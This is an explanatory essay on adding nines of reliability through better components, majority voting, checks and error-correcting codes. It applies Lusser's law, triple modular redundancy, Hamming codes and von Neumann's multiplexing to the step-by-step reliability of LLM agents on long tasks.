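# Redundancy, error correction and better components as ways to add nines of reliability

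## What a nine is and the two ways to add one

Engineers often state a system's reliability, the probability that it does its job, in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Each added nine cuts the probability of failure tenfold. The number of nines is −log₁₀(probability of failure), so 99.5% is about 2.3 nines. Refiners grade gold on the same scale, and computer operators apply it to uptime, where five nines means about 26 seconds of outage a month. For a machine or program that handles separate jobs, three nines means that one job in a thousand fails.

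People count nines because percentages near 100 look alike. A system that is 99% reliable fails a hundred times as often as one that is 99.99% reliable, though the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. VentureBeat quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work." This is one engineer's rule of thumb, but if it holds, going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%, even though it removes fewer than one failure per hundred jobs instead of nine.

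### How failures multiply in a chain

Nines run out quickly when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has N steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happens in the others. Then

P(job succeeds) = p × p × … × p = p^N.

Engineers know this as Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. If the steps differ, one multiplies their separate probabilities.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a series of actions, such as searching, editing a file or running a program. If a job has 100 steps and each step fails 1% of the time, the job succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The chance of getting through every step without a failure drops below 50% at step 69. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also calculates this.

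Now suppose the agent's owner needs the job to succeed 99% of the time. Solving p^100 = 0.99 gives p ≈ 0.9999, so each step needs four nines instead of its current two and can fail only about once in 10,000 tries.

| Failure per step | Nines per step | Success of the 100-step job | Longest job with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 36.6% | 1 step |
| 0.1% | 3 | 90.5% | 10 steps |
| 0.01% | 4 | 99.0% | 100 steps |
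| 0.001% | 5 | 99.9% | about 1,000 steps |

When failures are rare, the job's failure probability in the table is close to the step's multiplied by N, the number of steps, so a job ten times as long needs one more nine per step to stay as reliable. Google's engineers use a version of this for web services, called the "rule of the extra 9" (ACM Queue, 2017). Under this rule, a service that guarantees 99.99% availability needs 99.999% from every other service it cannot run without. One extra nine is enough for about ten such dependencies, and two are enough for about a hundred, but neither leaves room for the service's own faults.

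The same arithmetic also makes small gains per step look valuable. If an agent completes each step with probability p, the longest job it can finish with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible job about ten times as long.

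### Two routes to the missing nines

One way to get two more nines per step is to cut the step's own failure rate a hundredfold, for example with a better model, clearer instructions or a simpler step. The other way is to leave the step as it is and add safeguards around it, such as copies of the step and a vote, an error-correcting code, a check or a second try. Engineers call this redundancy. The component is the part whose failure rate they take as given when they add redundancy. In the example, it is a single call to the model. A copy is one of several components given the same job so that one failure doesn't have to spoil the result.

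Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe the two routes as orthogonal. Using existing models, they broke a task into its smallest steps and took a vote at each one, and their system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, which has tiny steps and exact rules. The result shows that redundancy can achieve very high reliability in a favourable setting, but most office work is harder to divide into steps like these.

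Redundancy works in two ways. One is to mask errors, which means producing the right output even though some part went wrong, without first finding out which. For example, three copies of a step can each give an answer, and a voter compares them and passes on the majority answer, so two right answers override a wrong one. An error-correcting code does something similar for data. The sender adds extra bits, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct the message even if a few bits flipped on the way.

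The alternative is to check each output, discard it if it is wrong, and run the step again. This adds little work when nothing goes wrong, whereas running three copies triples the work on every step. But redoing a step takes time, and the method requires a check that can tell right from wrong and work that is safe to repeat. An agent can recompute a sum, but it can't take back an email it has sent. Masking, in turn, can hide failures. A system of three copies keeps working after one of them dies, so its operators may not notice that it has lost its margin for another failure. Designers therefore often combine the two methods.

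In the ideal case for detection, the check never errs and a second try at a step fails 1% of the time, regardless of how the first one went. A step then fails for good only when both tries fail, which happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000. This adds the two missing nines, and the 100-step job needs about one extra step on average, plus the checks. If the only check comes at the end of the job, however, each full run fails 63.4% of the time, and the owner must allow for up to eleven complete runs for a 99% chance of finishing the job correctly.

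The two routes also reinforce each other. If a better model first cuts the step's failure rate to 0.1%, one perfect check and one fresh try cut it to one in a million, so each extra nine in the component adds two to the system.

### Independent failures, random faults and systematic faults

The multiplication 0.01 × 0.01 is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that learning that one copy or try failed doesn't change the probability that the other did. In symbols, P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails). For example, if two people in different cities each rely on a battery alarm clock that fails one morning in 100, both oversleep on the same morning about once in 10,000 mornings. If one person plugs two clocks into the same socket, a single power cut silences both, so the second clock adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent. This is a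 common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several copies fail together.

Whether failures are independent depends largely on the kind of fault that causes them. A random fault may not recur when someone repeats the same operation. If static on a phone line drowns out a word, the caller can say it again and it may come through. A systematic fault is a fault in design or knowledge, and it recurs whenever the same input does. If a cookbook misprints a teaspoon of salt as a tablespoon, baking three cakes instead of one does not help, because every cake made from that recipe will be too salty.

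Industrial safety engineers have long distinguished random failures from systematic ones. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, contrasts physical faults such as wear, which strike at random times, with errors of specification and design, which make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs. He cites an analysis of 34 control-system incidents in which most seemed to stem from an inadequate specification, though he warns that the sample is too small to generalise from. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes that engineers can reproduce a systematic failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as a failure whose cause can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation.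 Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, points out that the IEC's definitions are inconsistent with each other. Both are still useful for adding nines, since the first gives engineers a way to test for a systematic failure and the second rules out repairs that leave the design, process, procedures and documentation unchanged.

Language models can make both random and persistent errors. A model usually samples its output with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a wrong answer now and a right one a moment later. It can also hold a false belief or misread an instruction the same way nearly every time. Meyerson and colleagues make it an informal condition of their voting method that, at each step, no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a wrong answer is more likely, adding votes makes the error more certain. Wang and colleagues found similarly persistent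 errors when they examined 95 failed agent runs. In 56 of them, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated after returning to an earlier state.

### Where the chain formula goes wrong

The formula p^N assumes that steps fail independently and that any failed step spoils the job. (A system can have independence between steps without independence between copies of one step, or the reverse.) Real agents often violate both assumptions, and p^N can then be higher or lower than their actual reliability.

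Suppose the 1% failure rate is an average over two kinds of run. In nine runs out of ten the agent makes no errors, and in the tenth it misunderstands the task and fails 10% of its steps. The average is still 1% per step, but about 90% of the jobs now succeed, compared with the 36.6% the formula predicts. Something like this does seem to happen. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, treats independent compounding only as a useful null model. It cites a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and it rarely recovered.

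Other results fall below the formula's prediction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B finished 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long. It finished 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in a wrong action or guess. That is plausible, but the shortfall would also appear if the longer tasks had harder steps. The ten models together did better than the formula predicts. They averaged 76.3% on the short tasks, which gives a prediction of 34% for the long ones, and they finished 50.5%.

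A job can also survive a bad step if the agent notices the error later and fixes it before it does harm. In the example, repairing nine errors out of ten has the same effect as cutting the step failure rate to 0.1%, which raises job success to about 90%. Reaching 99% requires repairing 99 errors out of 100. Wang and colleagues account for delays in repair with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated or lost. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of destroying a contaminated one. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 60% survive.

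Those parameters are illustrative, and the evidence on actual repair is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues studied failed runs, which a language model annotated. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the job failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents correct an error and the run succeeds.

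All this makes it risky to estimate the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time from measurements at 50%, where most of the data are. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. On that model, the task an agent completes 99% of the time is about 1/70 as long as the one it completes half the time, just as the agent in the example completes 69 steps half the time and one step 99% of the time. A year later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned that model after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data and found that the failure rate fell as tasks went on. With the typical shape Hamilton found, the 99% task is less than a thousandth as long as the 50% one. A rival curve that fits slightly better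 gives a 99% task twenty times as long as Hamilton's curve does, and Ord now calls the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain".

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes even the falling failure rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same curve, because most successes at long task lengths come from the easy tasks. Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish the two explanations, given some assumptions. Repeated runs of five leading models were evidence against a falling rate in an earlier release of the data, but in a later release the result depended on how the researchers had obtained the human times. Running a particular job many times is a better guide to its reliability than extrapolating from a curve based on other tasks.

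### The order of work

Someone who has to add a nine, or to judge whether somebody else has, can take the work in this order.

1. Set the target for the whole job, then work back to the step. In the example, 99% for the job means one failure in 10,000 per step.
2. Compute the ideal gain: what the copies, codes, checks or retries would buy if failures were independent. A design that misses the target even on this assumption is probably not worth building.
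3. Test independence by comparing how often copies fail together with the product of their separate failure rates. Any excess limits what further copies can add, down to a shared-failure floor that no amount of voting removes.
4. Improve the component, starting with the faults that the copies share, since more copies will not fix those.
5. Compare the routes at equal cost, counting money and time, and including the cost of the voter or the check.
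6. Check the result by running whole jobs and counting failures. Multiplying the measured step rates is no substitute, because it brings the assumption of independence back in.

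## What voting among copies buys if they fail independently

Suppose the agent's owner runs every step three times and takes the majority answer. The vote fails only if at least two of the three copies are wrong. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, all three fail with probability p³. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three can be the one that is right. Together,

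P(vote fails) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01, a step fails with probability 0.000298, or about 3 times in 10,000 instead of 100. The 100-step job then succeeds with probability (1 − 0.000298)^100, which is 97.1%. That is far better than the 36.6% with one copy per step, but it misses the 99% target.

With five copies, the vote fails when three or more are wrong. For any odd number N of copies,

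P(vote fails) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to k = N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, gives the equivalent sum for any system that works as long as k of its n parts do. For the running example it yields these ideal figures, which assume a perfect voter as well as independent copies:

| Copies per step | Failure per step | Nines per step | Success of the 100-step job |
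|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 36.6% |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 3.5 | 97.1% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 5.0 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 6.5 | 99.997% |

When p is small, the first term of the sum, in which a bare majority of the copies is wrong, accounts for almost all of the failure probability. Each extra pair of copies therefore multiplies the failure probability by between 3p and 4p. A pair adds about half a nine at p = 0.1, one and a half at p = 0.01, and two and a half at p = 0.001.

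Voting helps good components more than poor ones. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) therefore proposed redundancy as a supplement to reliable parts and simple designs. In the example, if the owner can cut the failure rate of a single call from 1% to 0.58%, three copies instead of five are enough to meet the 99% target.

Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* that three copies with a vote remain the most widely used scheme, and that five or more often bring diminishing returns. By the formula alone, the fourth and fifth copies cut failures about thirtyfold here, just as the second and third did. Flad and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to factors the formula leaves out, such as extra circuitry and more complicated voters. Some critical systems use five copies anyway,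 because they have to keep working after two copies fail.

The formula also counts a step as failed whenever the right answer lacks a majority. This is exact if only two outputs are possible. If there are more, two wrong copies may disagree with each other, and the voter can at least raise an alarm when it finds no majority.

### Where to put the votes

Lyons and Vanderkulk were interested in computers for space and military missions during which nobody could make repairs. A typical requirement was a 95% chance of running for about 100 hours without failing, but computers then failed about once every 100 hours on average. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last about twenty times as long.

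A machine with a constant failure rate has a 36.8% chance of surviving for its own mean time to failure, almost the same as the agent's 36.6% chance of finishing its job. In both cases, taking a majority vote among three copies makes success less likely, because each copy is more likely to fail than to succeed. If the agent's owner runs the whole job three times and votes on the final results, the chance of a correct majority is 3 × 0.366² − 2 × 0.366³, or 30.4%.

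Voting works if it happens earlier. Suppose that after each vote all three copies continue from the winning answer. Voting every 50 steps gives a 42.9% chance of success, voting every 10 steps gives 77.1%, and voting at every step gives the 97.1% in the table, all with 300 model calls. The success rates differ because a vote at the end fails when any two runs contain an error at any step, whereas a vote at each step fails only when two copies get that same step wrong.

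Lyons and Vanderkulk's design, triple modular redundancy, applies this to hardware. Engineers divide the computer into modules, build three copies of each, and put voters between one module and the next. If the voters never fail, dividing the computer into 60 modules raises its reliability from 37% to 95%, and using more modules can bring it as close to 100% as the designer likes. With m equal modules, each copy fails with probability about 1/m, so the computer fails with probability about m × 3(1/m)² = 3/m. The million-step system of Meyerson and colleagues uses the same effect by voting at each of its smallest steps.

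### When the voter fails

Johnson (2022) points out in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that the simplest version of triple modular redundancy, which has a single voter, can be no more reliable than that voter. Suppose the agent's voter picks the wrong answer once in 10,000 steps. With five copies per step, the job succeeds 98.9% of the time instead of 99.9%, because the voter's errors alone use up the whole allowance for failure. A few lines of code can compare numbers almost perfectly, but if the answers are paragraphs, the owner may need another model call to decide which agree, and that call could easily err more often than once in 10,000.

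Hardware designers can protect against voter failures by tripling the voters too, so that each copy of the next module receives its input from its own voter. If a single voter fails, only one copy receives bad input, and the other two outvote that copy at the next stage.

But every extra module brings extra voters, and these can fail as well. Let v be the probability that a voter fails during the mission. A failed voter has the same effect as a failure of the copy it feeds, so the two together fail with probability of about 1/m + v. For a computer that on average suffers one failure per mission when it has no redundancy, the probability that the triplicated machine fails is about

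3m(1/m + v)² = 3(1/m + 2v + mv²).

Dividing the machine into more modules shrinks 1/m and increases mv². The sum is smallest at m = 1/v, where a module is as likely to fail as its voter. With v = 0.001, the most reliable design has 1,000 modules and is 98.8% reliable. It contains as much voting circuitry as computing circuitry, which makes it six times the size of the original computer. Lyons and Vanderkulk noted that 67 modules give 95% reliability in a machine only 3.2 times the original size. Beyond 1,000 modules, reliability falls, and it approaches zero as the number of modules grows.

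Later work on reprogrammable chips found a similar optimum. Radiation can flip the memory cells that set such a chip's wiring, so engineers periodically rewrite the cells to clear the errors. *Dependability modeling and optimization of triple modular redundancy partitioning for SRAM-based FPGAs* (2018) modeled these chips and found that more partitions are always better if voters are perfect. If voters fail at a rate of 0.005 per hour, four partitions beat both two and eight, unless the rewrites are hours apart. *On the Optimal Design of Triple Modular Redundancy Logic for SRAM-based FPGAs* (2007) tested a circuit and also found a medium partition best. That version let through about a quarter as many wiring errors as ordinary triple modular redundancy. The limit there came from how partitioning affects the wiring, so adding voters may not help even if they are nearly perfect.

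Tripling the voters also leaves three outputs that must eventually be reduced to one. Johnson gives the example of a bank, which has to display one balance per account however many computers calculated it. Where the output is a physical force, the machinery can do the voting. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, Sklaroff's 1976 account of the Shuttle's design, describes four channels that push on the same hydraulic actuator. When more than two channels are operating, the actuator automatically bypasses one whose pressure differs too much from the rest.

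Voting is also harder when correct copies disagree slightly. Three working temperature sensors rarely give identical readings, so a strict majority voter may find no two that match. Johnson suggests taking the middle of the three values. If one sensor goes wrong, the middle value is still either a correct reading or between two correct readings. He also suggests voting on the sensor readings before the controller uses them, as well as on its final output. This keeps a bad reading out of the calculation but requires more voters.

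### Short missions and long ones

If three copies each fail independently with probability p, a majority of them fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. This equals p when p is one half, so voting among three copies is more reliable than using one copy when p is below one half and less reliable when p is above it. If each copy fails 60% of the time, the majority fails 64.8% of the time.

For a machine that wears out or breaks during use, this turns into a limit on time. Suppose each copy has a constant hazard rate λ, meaning that a copy that is still working always has the same chance of failing in the next hour, and that nobody repairs it. The copy survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), so a voted trio survives with probability

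R(t) = 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt).

The trio is more reliable than a single copy until about 69% of a copy's mean life has passed, when each copy's reliability, e^(−λt), falls to one half. After that, a single copy is more reliable.

The trio's mean life is also shorter than a single copy's. With three copies running, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average, and the second comes another 1/(2λ) after that. The total is 5/(6λ), compared with 1/λ for a single copy. The voting system stops working at the second failure, even though the remaining good copy might have kept working for a long time.

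The trio's shorter mean life hardly matters on a short mission, because two copies rarely fail so early. After 1% of a copy's mean life, the chance of having failed is about 1% for a single copy and about 0.03% for the trio. Malaiya compares how long each system can run before its reliability drops below 95%. If copies fail once a year on average, a single copy can run for 0.05 years, or 19 days, and the trio for 0.145 years, or 53 days. *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of course notes from University of Houston-Clear Lake, calls the mean-life comparison a pitfall of relying on a single figure. A buyer who needs a machine to work for one flight should compare designs by their reliability over that flight, because ranking them by mean life would put the trio below the single copy.

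Repair helps because a trio that gets a new copy after each failure never has only one working copy for long. Lyons and Vanderkulk noted that voters can be adapted to show which unit has failed, and that engineers can replace it while the computer runs. Model calls don't wear out, and an agent that votes at every step makes three new calls each time, so the time limit doesn't apply. But voting still helps only if each copy is right more than half the time on that step.

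### When one working copy is enough

A majority vote among three copies fails when two of them fail, even if the third still works. If any one working copy could do the job, the system would fail only if all three failed, which has probability p³. At p = 0.01 that is one in a million, about 300 times less often than with a vote. Two copies would be enough to meet the 99% target, just as a perfect check and one fresh try are.

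The catch is that something has to identify the working copy. Two copies that disagree reveal an error without showing which of them made it. Designers therefore use a backup only when they can detect that the main copy has failed. Malaiya calls the probability of detecting the failure and switching over successfully the coverage, C. If both copies fail with probability p, the system fails with probability

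p − Cp(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 3p² − 2p³ gives C = 1 − 2p. Leaving aside false alarms, one backup is therefore more reliable than a vote among three copies if its coverage exceeds 1 − 2p, which is 98% in the example. If the check catches only 90% of the errors, a step with one backup fails about 0.11% of the time, almost four times as often as with a three-way vote. The better the component, the better the check has to be for the backup to be more reliable than the vote, because missed failures shrink only in proportion to p while the vote's failures shrink with p².

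The Space Shuttle relied first on voting and then on self-tests. Four identical computers did the flight-critical calculations, and by comparing outputs and voting they could identify the first two to fail. Once only two remained, a disagreement no longer showed which was at fault, so the system had to rely on each computer's tests of itself. Sklaroff calculated that two computers were better than one at this stage only if coverage, the share of failures these tests catch, exceeded 50%. The threshold is 50% because two computers are about twice as likely as one to suffer a failure. With full coverage, the set of computers was 5.5 times less likely to fail than with 50% coverage.

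Orion, the crew capsule of NASA's Artemis programme, checks for errors within each copy instead of voting among copies. Logan Kugler, quoted in *Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), describes four flight control modules, each with two processors that do the same calculation. If the two disagree, the module stops sending output, and the capsule uses the next healthy module on a fixed list. The system doesn't have to work out which processor was wrong, because it sets aside the whole pair. The rocket that launches Orion uses voting, according to NASA's *There's A Traitor Among Us*.

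The right scheme depends largely on how a copy fails. *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Loveless, 2016) matches backups to computers that stop and produce nothing, and majority voting to computers that produce wrong values. Byzantine faults, in which a faulty unit sends different values to different receivers, are harder to handle. Surviving one generally requires at least four units that fail independently and exchange two rounds of messages before voting. A backup can easily replace an agent that crashes, but catching a plausible wrong answer requires a vote or a good check.

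### Juries

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, applied the majority formula to groups of people who vote between two options, such as guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains his theorem. If the voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, larger groups are more often right, and their reliability approaches 100% as they grow. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse, and a jury of one is the most reliable.

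When voters are slightly better than chance, adding more of them improves the majority's accuracy slowly. If each is right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 64.8% of the time, a jury of 11 about 75%, and a jury of 101 about 98%. If each is right 40% of the time, a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions about voters, independence and competence, are in tension. For example, jurors who all hear the same misleading witness are likely to go wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified assumptions, but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. Copies of a machine can also fail together. With seven copies per step, the ideal failure rate in the example is about one in three million.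 A mistake that all seven shared on one step in a million would roughly quadruple that rate.

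## Correcting errors in data and in computation

Voting among three copies triples the resources needed for every step. Error-correcting codes protect data with much less overhead, because the sender knows the correct message in advance.

Suppose a sender transmits four bits over a channel that flips each bit independently with probability 1%. Without protection, at least one bit arrives wrong 3.9% of the time. The simplest remedy is to send each bit three times, for a total of 12 bits, and have the receiver take the majority. Each voted bit is then wrong with probability 0.000298, the same figure as for three copies of an agent's step, and at least one of the four is wrong 0.12% of the time.

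Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, found a way to do almost as well with seven. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, traced his interest to large computing machines, which have to perform a great many operations without a single error in the end result. In his (7,4) code the sender numbers the positions in a block from 1 to 7, puts the four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and puts check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones even in a group of four positions:

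- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The receiver counts the ones in each group again. If a single bit has flipped, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. For example, if bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and the receiver flips bit 6 back. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for each of the seven positions and one for no error.

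The code cannot correct two flips in the same block. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, check 1 still passes because it contains both, while checks 2 and 4 fail. The receiver then flips bit 6, which was right. The probability of two or more flips among seven bits is 1 − 0.99⁷ − 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶, or 0.20%.

| Method | Bits sent | Chance that the four data bits arrive wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 3.9% |
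| Hamming's (7,4) code | 7 | 0.20% |
| Each bit sent three times | 12 | 0.12% |

Hamming's code adds 1.3 nines for three extra bits. Sending everything three times adds 1.5 nines for eight.

### How cheap a code can be

A sender who relies on repetition has to keep adding copies to get more nines, so the useful share of the transmission shrinks towards zero. Claude Shannon, also at Bell Laboratories, proved in 1948 that a sender can avoid this. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability p, there are codes that make errors as rare as anyone likes while carrying any number of useful bits per sent bit below

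C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the channel flips each bit with probability p = 0.01, its capacity C is about 0.92 useful bits per bit sent. Threefold repetition carries 0.33 and Hamming's code carries 0.57, and neither makes errors arbitrarily rare.

Codes can use so few check bits because the number of errors in a long block is predictable. In a block of seven bits, the sender has to allow for one flip, which is 14% of the block, even though the average is only 0.07 flips. In a block of a million bits, the number of flips is nearly always within a few hundred of 10,000, so the sender has to allow for only slightly more than 1%. The check bits must identify which of the likely error patterns occurred, which takes about 81,000 check bits for a million-bit block. Each check covers many data bits, so the whole block shares the protection. Repetition instead adds two spare bits for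 each data bit, and most of the spares protect a bit that never flips.

Shannon proved that good codes exist but gave no practical way to decode them. Engineers needed until the 1990s to come close to his limit with a reasonable amount of computation. Long blocks also cause delay, since the receiver has to wait for the whole block.

The calculation also applies only when errors do not come in bursts. Suppose the channel still flips 1% of the bits, but always two neighbours at a time, so that a burst starts at one position in 200. A burst that starts at any of the first six bits of a seven-bit Hamming block puts both flips inside the block. The code cannot correct two flips, so the block fails about 3% of the time. Four unprotected bits would fail about 2.5% of the time, so the code makes failure more likely. Engineers handle short bursts by interleaving, which means sending the first bit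 of several blocks, then the second bit of each, and so on. A burst then damages several blocks by one bit each, and the receiver can repair them all as long as the burst is no longer than the number of interleaved blocks.

Finally, the receiver's decoder has to work. That is a safe assumption for a phone or a disk drive, because the electronics err far less often than the radio link or the magnetic surface. It is less safe when the decoder is built from the same unreliable parts as the rest of the system.

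Error-correcting codes can protect an agent's files and messages, but not its reasoning. Check bits must be calculated from the right answer, and the agent runs a reasoning step to find that answer. This is why the usual way to mask errors in computation is still to run several copies and take a vote, despite the extra computation.

### When the correcting parts fail too

*Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) states the problem for computation in a typical way. An engineer has a system that performs a computation with some probability of error, and must design a reliable one that performs the same computation with the same types of parts. The mathematician John von Neumann had addressed this problem in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952.

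In the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) called a logic gate an organ and assumed that every organ gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. He began with a memory that holds one bit by passing it round a loop. The bit may flip at each pass, and after s passes the memory's advantage over a coin toss is (1 − 2ε)^s times its initial value. If ε is 0.005, the memory is right 68% of the time after 100 passes, and after 1,000 it retains almost no information about the original bit. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that information decays wherever a computer keeps it, so the computer has to restore it continually.

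Von Neumann's tool for restoring it was the majority organ, a gate with three inputs that outputs whatever at least two of them carry. It is a voter that can itself fail. Suppose the three inputs should all be the same and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority of them is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, the formula for three voting copies. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails. Together these give

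η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The outputs of three such organs can be fed into another one, and the step repeated. If ε is 1% and the original inputs are wrong 20% of the time, the error falls to 11%, then 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and settles at 1.03%. If ε is 20%, the error rises even when the original inputs are wrong only 1% of the time. It goes to 20%, then 26%, then 30%, and eventually approaches 50%, which is no better than chance.

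The boundary is ε = 1/6. Below it, the error settles at

η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))) ≈ ε + 3ε²,

provided the inputs start out right more than half the time. At or above 1/6, no level of error other than one half can maintain itself.

Even below the limit, the final error stays slightly above ε, because the last organ's own errors go uncorrected, as a single voter's do. If the agent's voter is a model call that also errs 1% of the time, a step with three copies and a vote fails 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a step with no vote.

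The map from η to η* also requires the errors in the three inputs to be independent. To guarantee this, von Neumann tripled the entire network behind each majority organ, then tripled the networks behind those. His proof for this construction requires ε to be below 0.73%. The construction uses about 3^μ organs, where μ is the number of organs a signal passes through in sequence. A calculation with μ = 160, an ordinary depth even then, would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ organs, more than the number of electrons in the universe as he understood it.

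### Bundles of lines

To avoid both the limit set by the last organ's error rate and the repeated tripling, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires meant to carry the same bit. A bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are on and no if at most 7% are on, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Because no single organ produces the whole output, the output can be more reliable than any one organ.

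To perform a logical operation on two bundles, the machine uses N gates, each of which takes one line from each bundle. Von Neumann worked out the details for the NAND gate, which he called the Sheffer stroke. A NAND gate outputs "no" only when both its inputs are "yes", and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. Errors accumulate from one operation to the next. If 3% of the lines are wrong in each of two bundles that should both mean "yes", about 6% of the output lines will be wrong, and another operation may push the bundle out of its permitted range.

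After every operation, a restoring organ reduces the share of wrong lines in the bundle. In the easiest version to follow, each of the N lines splits into three, the machine shuffles all the lines, and N majority organs each take three of them and output the majority value. If 7% of the lines are wrong before this stage, about 1.4% are wrong after it, plus any errors the majority organs add.

The shuffle, a fixed permutation of the wires chosen to look random, gives each majority organ three lines whose errors are unrelated. Without it, an organ could receive three branches of the same line, which are all right or all wrong together, and the vote would change nothing. In the NAND version, two layers of NAND gates with shuffled inputs replace the majority organs, so each operation takes 3N gates in all.

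The NAND scheme has a limit of ε = 0.0107. If gates fail more often than that, the risk of a malfunction stays above some fixed level however large the bundles are. Below the limit, larger bundles can make malfunctions as rare as the designer wants. Von Neumann calculated the results for ε = 0.005, about half the limit. Michael Godfrey of Stanford University, who prepared a corrected edition in 2010, found an error in one formula, and the edition adds recalculated values that are somewhat higher:

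| Lines per bundle | Malfunction probability, original | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

With 1,000 lines, the bundle malfunctions about five times as often as a single gate fails. It needs about 2,000 lines to be more reliable than one gate, and after that each additional thousand or so adds about one nine of reliability.

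Von Neumann then applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. The tubes switch 1.4 × 10¹³ times in eight hours, so each multiplexed operation may fail with a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. With three gates per line in every operation, the machine would need about 105 million tubes. But making the bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times as reliable. The design needs so many tubes because it starts so close to the limit, and going from there to extreme reliability takes comparatively few more.

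He also applied the calculation to the human brain. Assuming 10¹³ basic organs that each act ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years, he got a bundle size of 28,000. He corrected this to 23,000 because bundling would leave fewer separate operations to protect. Allowing a serious error every six months reduced it only to 19,000. He concluded that the technique was impractical with the components of his day, though perhaps not for nerve cells. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because he had to assume neurons more reliable than real ones were likely to be.

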